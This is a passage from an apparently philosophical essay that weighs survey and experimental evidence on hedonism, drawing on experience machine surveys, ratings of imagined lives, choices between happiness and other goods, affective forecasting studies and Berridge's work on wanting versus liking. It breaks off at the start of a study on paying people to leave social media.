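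Status quo bias probably accounts for only part of this difference of about 40 points. In Weijers's slides, acceptance rose by 16 points when he removed irrelevant details from Nozick's story, by another 12 when the choice was for a stranger, and by another 12 when the stranger had already spent half his life in the machine. Only the last step changes the status quo alone. An earlier round with other students gave a similar result. The machine was chosen by 75 out of 124 for a stranger who had already divided his life between the machine and reality, and by 45 out of 93 for a stranger who had only been offered a place in one. That difference just missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

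Choosing for a stranger may also weaken the bias, but it changes the question too. People who would find a life in the tank pointless for themselves may consider only whether Boris will be all right. If so, their answers about Boris are a better guide to what they think about well-being than their answers about themselves.

Even so, people can favour the machine without being hedonists. Rowland notes that Boris would have a far more enjoyable life there, so someone could think that reality is good for him and still advise him to give it up. De Brigard's students seem to have weighed enjoyment against reality in this way, since 87% chose to stay in the machine when the alternative was prison, but only 50% when it was Monaco.

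Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy in either life, and gave it to 81 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Seventy-three of them (90%) said that he should choose reality. Seven of the eight who chose the machine gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or had thought, despite what the story said, that life there would be safer or more pleasant.

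The encyclopedia strongly objects that Rowland didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good, so a convinced hedonist would have had to choose an answer she disagreed with. But people who were indifferent should have chosen the machine about as often as reality, and hardly anyone chose it. Rowland also read people's explanations, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said that it made no difference. Leaving out the third answer probably didn't change the result much.

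The freebie problem is harder to dismiss, because Boris gives up no pleasure by choosing reality. Most respondents said that reality matters in itself, which suggests they were not just playing safe, but Weijers warns that people may invent reasons for a judgement after making it.

Weijers's and Rowland's results are compatible if many people think that reality is good for Boris but not worth losing so much pleasure. That view still contradicts hedonism about well-being.

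### Whether philosophers judge these cases better

One objection to all these surveys is that their participants were the wrong people to ask. Philosophers spend years learning to separate what is good for someone from what is good in other ways, and to accept the premises of strange imagined cases, so perhaps their judgements should count for more.

In 2018, Guido Löhr gave several versions of the experience machine to philosophers and laypeople. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both groups answered inconsistently from one version to the next, and the philosophers were only slightly more consistent. They were no better at following instructions. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the laypeople gave reasons that ignored the story's assumptions or added things to it. One philosopher wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son," although the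 instructions were to ignore them.

People can consistently answer two versions differently, because the versions may differ in ways that matter. Someone with commitments that Boris lacks can reasonably refuse the machine herself and recommend it to him. Sorting people's explanations into relevant and irrelevant ones also takes judgement, as the argument about "scary or unnatural" showed. But defenders of expertise need evidence that philosophers do better, and Löhr found very little. Philosophers may even be biased themselves, since most of them learned from textbooks that one ought to refuse.

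### Asking how well a life is going

The experience machine is an indirect way to find out what people think well-being is. A few researchers have instead described imagined lives and asked people how well those lives are going. *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, by Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues, summarises a 2019 manuscript in which Markus Kneer and Daniel Haybron did this. In the first two of their four studies, participants read about a man who is cheerful and satisfied only because he doesn't know that his family and friends despise him. Participants rated his life before and after they learned of the deception.

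As with Kagan's deceived businessman, a hedonist should give the same rating both times. Participants came fairly close to this. Their ratings depended mainly on his state of mind, whether Kneer and Haybron asked if he was happy, doing well or leading a good life. But the deception affected judgements of whether he was "doing well" or had a "good" or "enviable" life more than judgements of whether he was happy. The other two studies combined good and bad circumstances with good and bad states of mind. Circumstances had a sizeable effect on the ratings, but state of mind had a much larger one.

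Bronsteen and colleagues added desire theory to the comparison. In their first study, 1,253 people on Mechanical Turk each read one story about a man called Richard, who was a painter, an investor or a footballer. The stories varied either his happiness, his success, or whether he had wanted that career, and described the other two as constant. Participants then answered "How well did Richard's life go for him?" on a scale from 1 to 7. The average ratings were:

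| What varied | Low | Neutral | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 3.86 | 5.77 | 6.68 |
| Success | 5.42 | 5.95 | 6.71 |
| Getting the career he wanted | 5.59 | 5.56 | 6.55 |

Bronsteen and colleagues read this as evidence of pluralism, the view that several different things make a life go well, because Richard's rating was higher when each factor was high than when it was low. Happiness made the most difference overall, but its lead over the other two factors came almost entirely from the bottom of the scale. Between low and neutral, happiness raised the rating by 1.91 points, success by 0.53, and getting the career he wanted by nothing. Between neutral and high, happiness raised it by 0.91, success by 0.77, and getting the career he wanted by 0.99. People seem to think that being miserable is very bad for Richard, and that once he isn't miserable, success and getting what he wanted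 matter about as much as further happiness.

The wording of the unhappy version may exaggerate even this. The unhappy painter is sad throughout his life and also feels that he never fulfilled his promise, so readers could have marked him down for failing at something he cared about as well as for his sadness.

The second study set happiness directly against the other two factors, with 1,128 new participants who again each read one story. In one, Jenny teaches ballet in a small town, enjoys her work and goes bowling with friends, but has always wanted to be a famous ballerina in Paris and would still choose that life. In another she is the famous ballerina, has the life she always wanted and would still choose it, but feels bad from morning to night. Similar stories compared happiness with achievement, and others featured a doctor and a business owner. The average ratings out of 7 were:

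- happy but without what she wanted: 5.57
- happy but unsuccessful: 5.02
- successful but unhappy: 3.89
- unhappy but with what she wanted: 3.71

These figures suggest that happiness matters most, but they don't establish it, because Jenny's unhappiness may be more extreme than her disappointment. Suppose readers think happiness and getting what one wants count equally, and score each out of 10. They might give the ballet teacher 9 for happiness and 4 for getting what she wants, since she still has a job in ballet, for a total of 13. They might give the ballerina 1 and 8, for a total of 9. The teacher scores much higher even though neither factor counts for more.

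Bronsteen and colleagues recognise this problem and rely more on a statistical analysis of participants' own ratings of each character's happiness, success and getting what they wanted. The analysis estimates how strongly each of these ratings predicts the overall rating when the other two stay the same. In the stories that set happiness against success, the estimates were 0.57 for happiness, 0.41 for getting what one wanted and 0.20 for success. In those that set happiness against desire, they were 0.66 for happiness, 0.09 for getting what one wanted and 0.18 for success. This is better evidence, but it doesn't completely remove the difficulty, because the estimates are standardised and so depend partly on how widely the ratings vary. Stories with very happy and very unhappy characters can still make happiness look more important.

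The results also count against only some desire theories. The ballerina would choose her life again, but nothing in it seems to appeal to her from day to day. Heathwood, who thinks only desires that involve genuine attraction matter to well-being, could agree with the participants that her life is going badly.

### Philosophers' theories and other people's ratings

In a 2020 survey by the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers, 53% of professional philosophers accepted an objective list theory, 19% a desire theory and 13% hedonism. In the same survey, 77% said that they wouldn't enter the experience machine. Bronsteen and colleagues contrast these results with the importance their own participants gave to happiness. They suggest that philosophers may react as other people do but overrule those reactions after reflection, or that philosophers may react differently from the start because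 of their training or the kind of person who becomes a philosopher.

The contrast may be smaller than it looks, because Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers which theories they accept, while Bronsteen and colleagues asked people to rate lives. Someone who thinks happiness matters most, but that success and getting what one wants matter too, is not a hedonist. An objective list theory with pleasure near the top of the list would fit most of her ratings. If hedonism were the ordinary view, Richard's fame should have made no difference to readers' ratings once they knew how happy he was, unless they didn't believe the story's account of his happiness.

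Nearly all the participants in these studies came from English-speaking countries. In 2021 Kelly Inglis ran a related survey at a Chinese university, the first of its kind there according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. She described a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that gives constant pleasure, much like heroin, but doesn't simulate a world. Only 5.3% of her participants thought this was a good future that we should want to achieve. Inglis took the result as evidence against hedonism about well-being, but she asked about the whole future, not whether the machine would be good for the people in it, so the result bears more directly on hedonism about value. The survey also doesn't show whether Chinese and American students would agree about Boris.

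### How much a shared judgement proves

Surveys have weakened Nozick's experience machine argument against hedonism. Whether people refuse to plug into the machine depends on whether they are choosing for themselves or for someone else, and on which life they are told they already have. Some of these details have nothing to do with whether reality is good for a person, so the refusals are weaker evidence than textbook writers assumed.

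It doesn't follow that hedonism is true. The 55% who chose the machine for Boris could be as mistaken as the 84% who refused it for themselves, and the near-unanimity Rowland found could reflect a habit of mind that evolution or upbringing gives everyone. Bronsteen and colleagues argue that ordinary opinion is relevant to what well-being is, especially for those who think a person's good must be something she can care about, but they don't claim that their results settle the question. A rating out of 7 measures only what people think now, and they can come to care about many things.

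Some results are stable, yet hardly anyone would base a theory on them. Psychologists have found that people rate a very good life that ends abruptly as better than the same life with some mildly pleasant years added. This is called the James Dean effect, after the film star who died at 24. If these ratings are right, the added years make a person worse off, even though she enjoys them. But few of the people who gave the ratings would refuse extra years for that reason if a doctor offered them.

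## Surveys of what people would choose

Ratings of imagined lives are an uncertain guide to what people would choose, so researchers have also asked people about their choices. The answers test psychological hedonism more directly. If someone expects one option to make her happier and knowingly picks the other, she seems to want something besides her own happiness. The fictional Ines did this when she left the seed company, and economists have put similar choices to thousands of real people.

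### More pay or more sleep

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, surveyed 2,699 people: patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of American adults who answered by phone, and students at Cornell University. In one scenario, two new jobs differ only in hours and pay. The first pays $80,000 a year and allows about 7.5 hours of sleep a night. The second pays $140,000, but its unusual hours allow only about 6. Most respondents said both which job they would choose and which would make them happier. In Denver, the answers were:

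| | Would choose more sleep | Would choose more pay |
|---|---|---|
| Happier with more sleep | 58% | 12% |
| Happier with more pay | 1% | 29% |

So 13% gave different answers to the two questions, and nearly all of them would take the money although they expected to be happier with the sleep. If they had been careless, we would expect about as many to choose the sleep although they thought the money would make them happier. The two answers differed for 8% of the phone sample and 24% of the students, leaving out students who expected to be equally happy in either job. Among the students who thought the extra sleep would make them happier, 44% would still take the better-paid job.

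Across all 13 scenarios the two answers agreed 83% of the time, but the rate depended on what was at stake. As a check on the method, one scenario offered a free snack of sliced apple or sliced orange, where there is little to consider except enjoyment. Only 5% of students gave different answers. Another scenario offered a choice between a summer internship doing work they were passionate about and a boring one that would help them get a job. In that case 38% gave different answers, and almost all of them would take the boring internship while expecting the interesting one to make them happier.

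Most respondents gave different answers to the two questions in at least one scenario, so the overall figure doesn't mean that 83% of people always choose what they think will make them happiest. Others might also have given different answers if the terms had been different. Benjamin and colleagues tested this with a scenario about a painter choosing between a style that will make her famous only after her death and one that pays better now. Some people in Denver considered this choice at three different salaries. About 12% gave different answers to the two questions at any one salary, but 22% did so at least once.

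Asking people both questions may also have encouraged them to give different answers. The share who would choose an option differed from the share who expected to be happier with it by an average of 10.8 percentage points when the same people answered both questions, and by 7.4 points when separate groups each answered one.

### What people wanted besides happiness

To find out what else mattered, the researchers asked the Cornell students to compare the two options in each scenario on 11 other aspects of life, such as health, social life and sense of purpose. They then estimated how strongly each comparison predicted the students' choices when the others stayed the same. Expected happiness was the strongest predictor (0.46), followed by sense of purpose (0.12), control over one's life and the happiness of one's family (both 0.08), and social status (0.06). Expected happiness alone explained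 38% of the variation in choices, and adding all 11 other aspects raised this to only 41%.

The pattern varied by scenario. For the two jobs, purpose had an estimate of 0.17 and family happiness 0.07, while control and status made no detectable difference. For the internships, expected happiness had an estimate of 0.27, not far above family happiness (0.21), purpose (0.17) and status (0.16). Adding the other aspects raised the share of variation explained from 24% to 37%. Benjamin and colleagues had based the internship scenario and three others on decisions that students described as important in their own lives. People may therefore depart most from what they expect to make them happiest when the decision matters most to them.

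These estimates probably exaggerate how much people care about happiness itself. A student may want a job because it would please her family, and expect to be happy in it for the same reason. Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos illustrate the problem in *Would you choose to be happy?* (2017) with an analogy from an anonymous reviewer. Suppose we asked people which of two lives they would choose and which would make them smile more. They would usually pick the same life both times, but that may be because they expect to smile when they get what they want, not because smiling is their main goal.

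### Happiness against health, money and family

To avoid this problem, Adler and colleagues gave nearly 13,000 people in the UK and the US pairs of short life descriptions that stated how happy each person was. In one pair, the first person feels satisfied with life but doesn't have enough money to get by, and the second has enough money but doesn't feel satisfied. Other pairs replaced money with physical health, family, career success or education, and some replaced life satisfaction with day-to-day happiness or the sense that what one does is worthwhile.

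In both countries, about 60% of choices went to the life with more of whichever kind of happiness the pair described. When British respondents weighed life satisfaction against each of the other goods, the shares who chose the more satisfied life were:

- against career success: 77%
- against income, family or education: between 61% and 66%
- against health: 31%

Respondents also read longer descriptions of named people. Michael is healthy and strong but grumpy and anxious, and rates his happiness at 4 out of 10. Justin has a chronic disease that makes it hard to walk far and causes moderate pain several times a day, but he is cheerful and rates his happiness at 8. The preference for health was weaker with these fuller descriptions. Depending on the wording, 37% to 49% of British respondents and 46% to 56% of Americans preferred the happier but less healthy life, so the Americans were about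 evenly split.

The health result is less of a problem for hedonism than it looks. Justin's pain is itself unpleasant, and some respondents may have doubted that someone who hurts several times a day is really at 8 out of 10, and chosen Michael's life because they thought it would feel better. The income result is harder to explain this way, although respondents may also have doubted that someone who can't afford to get by could feel satisfied.

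The ranking also depends on how much of each good is at stake, as with the ballet teacher and the unhappy ballerina. Fewer people might have given up satisfaction if the alternative had been a modest income rather than hardship. So the study doesn't establish that happiness generally matters more than family or less than health.

For the same reason, we can't directly compare the 60% in this study with the 83% agreement in the earlier one. In *Would You Choose to be Happy?*, an earlier version of the paper, Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos (2015) suggest that the 83% was higher because it included people who wanted something else and expected it to make them happy. That is plausible, but the 60% would also change if the difference in happiness between the lives were larger or smaller.

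### How much each aspect of life counts

In *What Do People Want?*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tried to measure these trade-offs. Respondents recruited on Mechanical Turk first rated aspects of their own lives over the past year from 0 (the lowest level possible) to 100 (the highest). They then chose between changes of 1 to 8 points from those levels. For example, a respondent might choose between raising her family's happiness from 58 to 62 and raising her sleep from 40 to 47, with everything else in her life unchanged. In some questions, both changes were for the worse.

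The model assumes that a person multiplies the size of each change by the weight she gives that aspect and chooses the change with the larger product. It allows for random error, and people who answer more consistently count for more. A typical aspect has a weight of 1. The main estimates come from 896 people who made about 574,000 choices covering 126 aspects.

Family well-being, financial security and health had the highest weights, mostly between 5 and 20. "Your children's health", for which only parents' answers counted, had a weight of about 67. The standard survey measures of happiness and life satisfaction had weights of about 1.6 to 2, and social status was near the bottom. On these figures, a typical parent offered one point of her children's health or eight points of her own life satisfaction would choose as follows:

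- children's health: 1 × 67 = 67
- life satisfaction: 8 × 2 = 16

She would take the point of health even if the alternative were 30 points of life satisfaction. But no respondent faced a choice that extreme, because every change was between 1 and 8 points. A single answer could therefore show at most that one aspect counted more than eight times as much as another. The figure of 67 comes from using the model to combine many answers, so it is less certain than the ranking.

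Another problem is that points on different scales may not be comparable. The lowest possible level of a child's health is presumably death or something close to it, so a point on that scale may represent a bigger change than a point of life satisfaction. Benjamin and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a different unit, based on how much respondents' ratings of each aspect varied, and the ranking hardly changed.

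Even an accurate weight measures only how much people want *a little more* of something, given what they already have. Someone with plenty of water won't pay much for another glass, but this doesn't mean water is unimportant to her. For many aspects, people gave extra points more weight when their own rating was low. A person who is already fairly happy might therefore give up a few points of happiness for financial security, but refuse to give up most of her happiness for anything.

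Finally, respondents had to imagine one aspect changing while everything else stayed the same. A parent would find it hard to imagine her child getting sicker without imagining her own distress. If she didn't separate the two, the weight she gave her child's health includes some weight on her own happiness. "The absence of worry in your life" was also among the most valued aspects, and a hedonist would count freedom from worry as part of happiness. So the contrast between happiness and everything else is less sharp than it appears from the numbers.

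### Whether people aim only at their own happiness

These surveys are evidence against psychological hedonism, because in each of them many people preferred something else to more happiness for themselves. The fact that people often mispredict their feelings doesn't help the hedonist, because psychological hedonism is about the pleasure they *expect*, which is what the 2012 survey asked about.

A psychological hedonist might reply that people were seeking a different kind of pleasure from the one the question asked about. Perhaps students who chose the well-paid job were moved by the immediate thrill of accepting it, even if they expected a less happy life overall. Benjamin and colleagues' 2012 survey provides a partial test, because some students predicted their happiness over life as a whole and others predicted it for the few minutes after choosing. With either wording, students' choices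 differed from their predictions 22% of the time. But no student answered both versions, so someone who chose the boring internship despite expecting to feel worse for the next few minutes could have been thinking of her happiness ten years later.

Weakness of will is another possible explanation. To test this, Benjamin and colleagues asked many respondents which option they would *want* themselves to choose. The answer differed from their predicted choice 28% of the time, but aspects of life other than happiness still helped to explain the students' choices when the researchers excluded these cases. When asked about any differences between their choices and their expected happiness, only 7% of the students called their choices a mistake, though 23% thought they would regret them. Many explained that they were considering the happiness of family and friends, or goals such as a successful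 career.

The most obvious limitation is that the choices were hypothetical, so people could seem ambitious or devoted on a questionnaire without having to live with what they chose. In the 2025 study, aspects of life that people could admit to wanting without looking bad tended to get higher weights, but this explained only about 15% of the variation, and correcting for it left the ranking much the same. Benjamin and colleagues also cite evidence that hypothetical trade-offs resemble real ones, but some of it comes from experiments with beef steaks, and trade-offs involving steaks are easier to imagine than those involving a child's health.

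A little evidence comes from real decisions. Adler and colleagues describe a 2014 study of American medical graduates, whose rankings of training programmes helped determine where they would work. The graduates also predicted how happy they would be in each programme. Features such as prestige and career prospects had quite different weights in their rankings and in their predictions.

A 2015 study by the economists Marc Fleurbaey and Hannes Schwandt, which Adler and colleagues also mention, points the other way. It asked Americans whether they could think of feasible changes that would raise their own well-being scores, and the results suggested that about 90% were already trying to maximise those scores. But a person could take every easy opportunity to be happier and still give up happiness for her children when she has to choose, and those choices are what matter for psychological hedonism.

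A hedonist can still say that all these people unconsciously expected more pleasure from what they chose. Surveys can't rule this out, since people can report only the expectations they are aware of. But the hedonist needs evidence of such unconscious expectations, and the choices don't provide it.

### From choices to well-being

It is tempting to conclude that hedonism about well-being is false too:

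1. People sometimes choose an option although they expect another to make them happier.
2. When they do this, they choose what they think is better for them.
3. What people think is better for them is evidence of what *is* better for them.
4. So there is evidence that something besides happiness is good for people.

The surveys support the first step. The second is doubtful, because people make many choices for someone else's sake. In one of the 2012 scenarios, respondents imagined that they had promised to attend a close friend's birthday dinner and then won front-row seats to see their favourite musician the same night. Of the students, 15% said they would go to the dinner even though they expected the concert to make them happier. They probably thought they owed it to their friend, not that the dinner would be better for them.

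This is an even bigger problem for the 2025 results. Benjamin and colleagues expect little difference in their surveys between what people prefer and what is good for them, though they note that philosophers distinguish the two. But the difference may be very large for the highest-ranked aspect. A parent who would give up much of her own happiness for her child's health is choosing for the child's good, and a hedonist can agree that she is making a real sacrifice. The study's finding that people want many things more than happiness is therefore compatible with hedonism about well-being.

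Choices about a person's own money, health or education are more relevant, because they needn't involve anyone else. More than a third of British respondents chose a life with enough money over a life they would feel satisfied with. But hardly anyone thinks money is good in itself. Some of these people may have wanted it for their families, and others for security or independence. These choices count against hedonism about well-being only if people wanted such things for their own good and not for the happiness they would bring, and the survey doesn't show how many did.

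Adler and colleagues also asked respondents which life was *better*, and their answers almost matched their choices. In the short descriptions, people were about one percentage point more likely to pick the happier life when asked which was better than when asked which they would choose. This would support the second step if "better" meant "better for the person living it". But the question didn't specify that, and a respondent could have meant that the life was more admirable or more useful to others, as Ines might say of her years on the project. If Scanlon is right that people seldom consider their own well-being when deciding what to do, many respondents may not have considered it until somebody asked.

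These choices don't all favour desire theories either, though those theories may seem to fit the results better. If Heathwood is right that only genuine attraction counts towards well-being, taking the boring internship may not benefit a student in itself, though it may help her get something that does.

The third step depends partly on which kind of happiness people are giving up. In Denver, people's choices conflicted with their expected life satisfaction 11% of the time, and with each of the two measures of happiness 17% of the time. This is unsurprising, because people probably judge how satisfied they would be partly by whether they would have the things they want. But a hedonist cares about how life feels. When Adler and colleagues specified the level of each kind of happiness, people were 5 to 7 percentage points more likely to choose the happier life if it offered more day-to-day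 happiness than if it offered more life satisfaction. Surveys that measure only life satisfaction may therefore understate how much people care about feeling good.

People's choices also depend on the lives they already have. In *Better the devil you know*, Adler, Dolan and colleagues (2021) asked 4,000 people in the UK and the US to choose between health and happiness. Happier people were more likely to choose the happy life, and healthier people the healthy one. They may have learned from experience how good these things are, as Mill's competent judges are supposed to do. But status quo bias could produce the same pattern, and if it did, their choices would be weaker evidence of what is good for them.

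## Experiments on wanting, predicting and enjoying

Some students told Benjamin and colleagues that they would take the better-paid job even though they expected it to make them less happy, but the choice was hypothetical, so their predictions were not tested. In other studies, researchers have followed people until they got what they wanted or failed to get it, and compared how they felt with how they had expected to feel.

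*Back to Bentham* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes two things economists and philosophers have called "utility". Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's decision, which economists usually infer from choices. Experienced utility is how pleasant or unpleasant the outcome is to live through, which is roughly what Bentham meant by the word. The two would match if people always correctly predicted what would be most pleasant for them and chose it.

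*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, a 1993 paper by Daniel Kahneman and three colleagues, reports an experiment in which wanting and enjoying diverged. Participants held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another trial they held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then for another 30 while the water warmed to 15°C, which most of them found less painful but still unpleasant. When they had to choose one trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 participants chose the longer one.

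The usual explanation is the peak-end rule, which the Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022) describes in a review of this research. People judge a past episode mostly by its worst moment and its last moments, and largely ignore how long it went on. Suppose that the pain has an intensity of 8 for the first minute and 6 for the extra half-minute:

- Short trial: total pain 60 × 8 = 480; average of worst and last moments (8 + 8) ÷ 2 = 8
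- Long trial: total pain 480 + (30 × 6) = 660; average of worst and last moments (8 + 6) ÷ 2 = 7

So the long trial contains more pain but seems less bad afterwards. On a simple desire theory, people who chose to repeat the long trial were better off for it, because they got what they wanted. A theorist who counts only informed desires can reply that these people would have chosen the short trial if they had remembered both trials correctly. Some might still have chosen the long one, since a person can care about how an episode ends.

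Patients judge a colonoscopy in much the same way, so a doctor could sometimes make them remember the procedure as less bad by adding a period of milder discomfort at the end. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, asks whether doctors should do this. A hedonist who adds up the pleasure and pain of each moment will say no, unless the better memory spares the patient enough distress later or makes the patient more willing to return for a test that could save their life.

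### Predicting feelings

Most choices depend on predictions, not memories. Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*, asked 33 assistant professors at the University of Texas how happy they would be in the years after a decision on tenure, which would give them a permanent post. They also asked former assistant professors, 47 who had got tenure there and 20 who hadn't, how happy they were in general. The average answers, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

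| | Forecast | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Got tenure, first five years | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| Missed tenure, first five years | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Got tenure, next five years | 5.65 | 5.82 |
| Missed tenure, next five years | 4.97 | 5.23 |

The assistant professors expected the decision to make a difference of about 2.5 points in the first five years, but the reported difference was about 0.5. Their forecasts for the following five years were fairly accurate.

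Only seven people had missed tenure within the previous five years, so the figure of 4.71 is very uncertain. The forecasts and the reports also came from different people. Gilbert and colleagues point out that those who would have minded most may have worked hardest for tenure and got it, so those who missed it may never have cared much.

To avoid this problem, they followed one group through an event none of them could control. They questioned 57 voters outside a polling station during the 1994 election for governor of Texas, and reached 25 of them by phone a month later. Supporters of Ann Richards, who lost, had expected their happiness to fall from 5.00 to 4.07 out of 7, but it was 5.33. They also thought better of the winner, George Bush, than they had expected to, though he hadn't yet taken office.

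Gilbert and colleagues attribute such results to a "psychological immune system". People find reasons why a loss wasn't so bad, and because they don't notice themselves doing it, they don't allow for it when they make predictions. This would explain why the errors were much larger for bad events than for good ones. For example, students without a partner predicted almost exactly how happy students in a relationship were. Another explanation is focalism. Someone who imagines losing an election thinks about the election and forgets that a month later she will mostly be thinking about work, friends and meals.

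Wilson and Gilbert (2005) list similar errors among students who got a dormitory they didn't want and people whose relationships had ended. The Happier Lives Institute describes a 2005 study of patients with kidney failure who depended on dialysis machines to filter their blood. On a scale from −2 to 2, the patients' average mood was 0.7 and that of healthy people was 0.8. Healthy people guessed that their mood would be −0.4 if they were patients. The patients also guessed wrong, predicting that their mood would be 1.2 if they were healthy.

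The patients may still have been right to want new kidneys. In another study, transplant patients expected their quality of life to rise by about 25 points out of 100, and a year later they rated the improvement at about 15. By their own rating, they had wanted something that made their lives better, though by less than they expected.

### Whether the question inflates the error

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argue that the usual method exaggerates people's mistakes in predicting their feelings. Researchers ask someone to imagine an event and predict how happy she will be in general. Later they ask how happy she is in general, without mentioning the event. But a person who has just imagined losing an election may take the first question to mean how happy she will be *when she thinks about losing*.

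Before the 2008 American presidential election, 394 students predicted how they would feel if Barack Obama won. Some predicted their happiness in general and others their happiness about the result, but the two groups gave almost the same answers. After he won, supporters of his opponent, John McCain, were about as unhappy about Obama's victory as they had predicted, but much happier in general than they had predicted. The correlation between forecasts and later reports was 0.89 for feelings about the result and 0.30 for feelings in general.

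In a follow-up survey, at least three quarters of the students who answered the general question said they had thought it was about the election. To make the question clearer, Levine and colleagues then asked students who were predicting their reaction to an exam grade to say first how they would feel about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood. This eliminated the overestimate for grades that were as good as expected or better, and reduced it by two thirds for disappointing grades.

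They also combined the results of 84 studies. The average overestimate was large (0.80 standard deviations) when researchers asked about general happiness after a delay, but almost exactly zero when they asked about the event immediately after it happened. Wilson and Gilbert objected in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that this analysis had left out contrary studies and misclassified others, and they recalculated the second figure as 0.50.

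Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, rejected most of these changes and added an experiment on the effect of a short delay. People who had read only a summary of a newspaper article about a child's death predicted how bad they would feel after reading all of it, averaging 4.92 on a 9-point scale. People who read the whole article rated how bad they felt at an average of 4.33 if asked immediately, 3.41 if they first answered questions about how well it was written, and 2.93 if they first watched a neutral video for two minutes. Only the immediate rating was close enough to the forecast that the difference could be due to chance.

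Both sides accept that people tend to overestimate how much an event will change their happiness in general. For a hedonist, this is the more important error, because every hour counts, and someone who is denied tenure will spend most of the next five years thinking about something else. But if people often misunderstand the question, they may know more about their future happiness than their answers suggest.

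In another series of studies, *Using emotion to guide decisions*, medical students ranking hospitals for their training, and other people choosing a college or a presidential candidate, said they relied more on how strongly they expected to feel than on how often or how long. They also predicted the strength of their feelings more accurately than the frequency or duration. This is only partly reassuring for a hedonist, since a year's happiness depends on how long feelings last as well as how strong they are. Feelings on ordinary days may be easier to predict than feelings about major events. The Decision Lab's *Why do we overestimate our emotional reactions to future events?* reports that Moeck and colleagues found smaller errors for ordinary days in two studies published in 2026.

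We stipulated that Ines knew her life would have been more pleasant at the seed company. A real plant biologist would have had to guess, and would probably have overestimated how miserable eight years of failed experiments would make her.

### Wanting without liking

A person can also feel drawn to something that she correctly predicts won't please her. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, at the University of Michigan, have studied how this happens, mainly in rats. They call the pull towards a reward "wanting" and the pleasure it gives "liking".

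The researchers first had to find a way to measure liking in an animal that can't describe it. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter. Rats that have eaten their fill lick their lips less when given the same sugar, so the reaction seems to reflect how much they enjoy the taste, not just the taste itself.

Many scientists in the 1980s thought that dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, produced pleasure. If so, a rat without dopamine shouldn't enjoy sugar. Berridge and Robinson used a toxin to destroy nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding. But when sugar water touched their tongues, they licked their lips as much as ever.

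Berridge and other colleagues then studied the opposite case, mice with a mutation that gave them unusually high levels of dopamine. These mice ran to a sweet reward more directly than ordinary mice and were harder to distract, but their faces showed no extra enjoyment when they got it. When the researchers injected rats with an opioid in a spot of about a cubic millimetre in the nucleus accumbens, deep in the brain, the rats licked their lips more at sugar. Injections elsewhere in the same region made them eat more without any sign that they liked the food more.

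These experiments separate wanting from liking, but they don't show that an animal can want something without expecting to enjoy it. The mice may have expected more pleasure than they got. Berridge and Mike Robinson published an experiment in 2013 that comes closer. Whenever a certain lever appeared, rats got a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and they learned to shrink away from the lever. The researchers then injected drugs that made the rats' bodies react as if they were dangerously short of salt, which they had never been. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed over and nibbled it, even though they had only ever found the salt water disgusting and hadn't yet tasted it in their new condition.

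This bears on Sober's reply to Butler that the expectation of pleasure could come first and produce the desire. The rats had no pleasant memory of the salt on which to base that expectation. A psychological hedonist could suggest that a salt-starved animal innately expects salt to be pleasant, but would need evidence of the expectation other than the behaviour it was meant to explain.

Berridge's experiments are good evidence that something can attract an animal even if past pleasure didn't make it attractive. They are weaker evidence about why someone like Ines would spend eight years on cassava. Berridge usually puts "wanting" in quotation marks to distinguish it from ordinary desires, which involve beliefs about the thing desired and plans for getting it. A psychological hedonist could still claim that all considered human plans aim at pleasure, and the surveys of choices are more relevant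 to that claim.

The distinction has been most influential in the study of addiction. In 1993 Robinson and Berridge proposed that repeated use of some drugs makes the dopamine system oversensitive. Seeing a syringe, or a street where they used to buy drugs, then gives addicts a stronger and stronger urge to use, though the drug is no more pleasant than before and may be less so. Because the change can last for years, it would explain why people relapse long after withdrawal symptoms have ended.

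Parfit's imaginary addict, who wakes each morning with a strong desire for a dose that gives her no pleasure, is therefore less far-fetched than she seems. Real cases like hers are also a problem for Heathwood's view that people take pleasure in getting what genuinely attracts them. If an addict's craving is genuine attraction, she should be pleased when she gets the drug, but on Robinson and Berridge's account she may not be. Heathwood could say that the craving is only a disposition to pursue the drug. But a craving feels much more like attraction than like the sense of duty that leads someone to visit a depressed acquaintance.

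The evidence in humans is less consistent. Brain scans have often found that former cocaine users release less dopamine than other people when they take a stimulant, although an oversensitive system should release more. Robinson and Berridge answer that the extra sensitivity may appear only where people expect drugs, and they do not expect them in a laboratory. Dopamine may also contribute to some human pleasures. In a 2019 experiment by Laura Ferreri and colleagues, 27 people listened to music after taking a drug that raises dopamine levels, a drug that blocks dopamine, or a placebo. They enjoyed the music more than usual when their dopamine was raised and less when it was blocked. Lip-licking in response to sugar may be a poor guide to pleasures that depend on anticipation, such as the pleasure of music.

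### Paying people to leave social media

Researchers can compare wanting with feeling in ordinary life by paying people to give up social media. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues asked American Facebook users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The typical answer was about $100. Of the 1,661 users who would accept $102 or less, they paid about a third, chosen at random, to deactivate and compared them with the rest.

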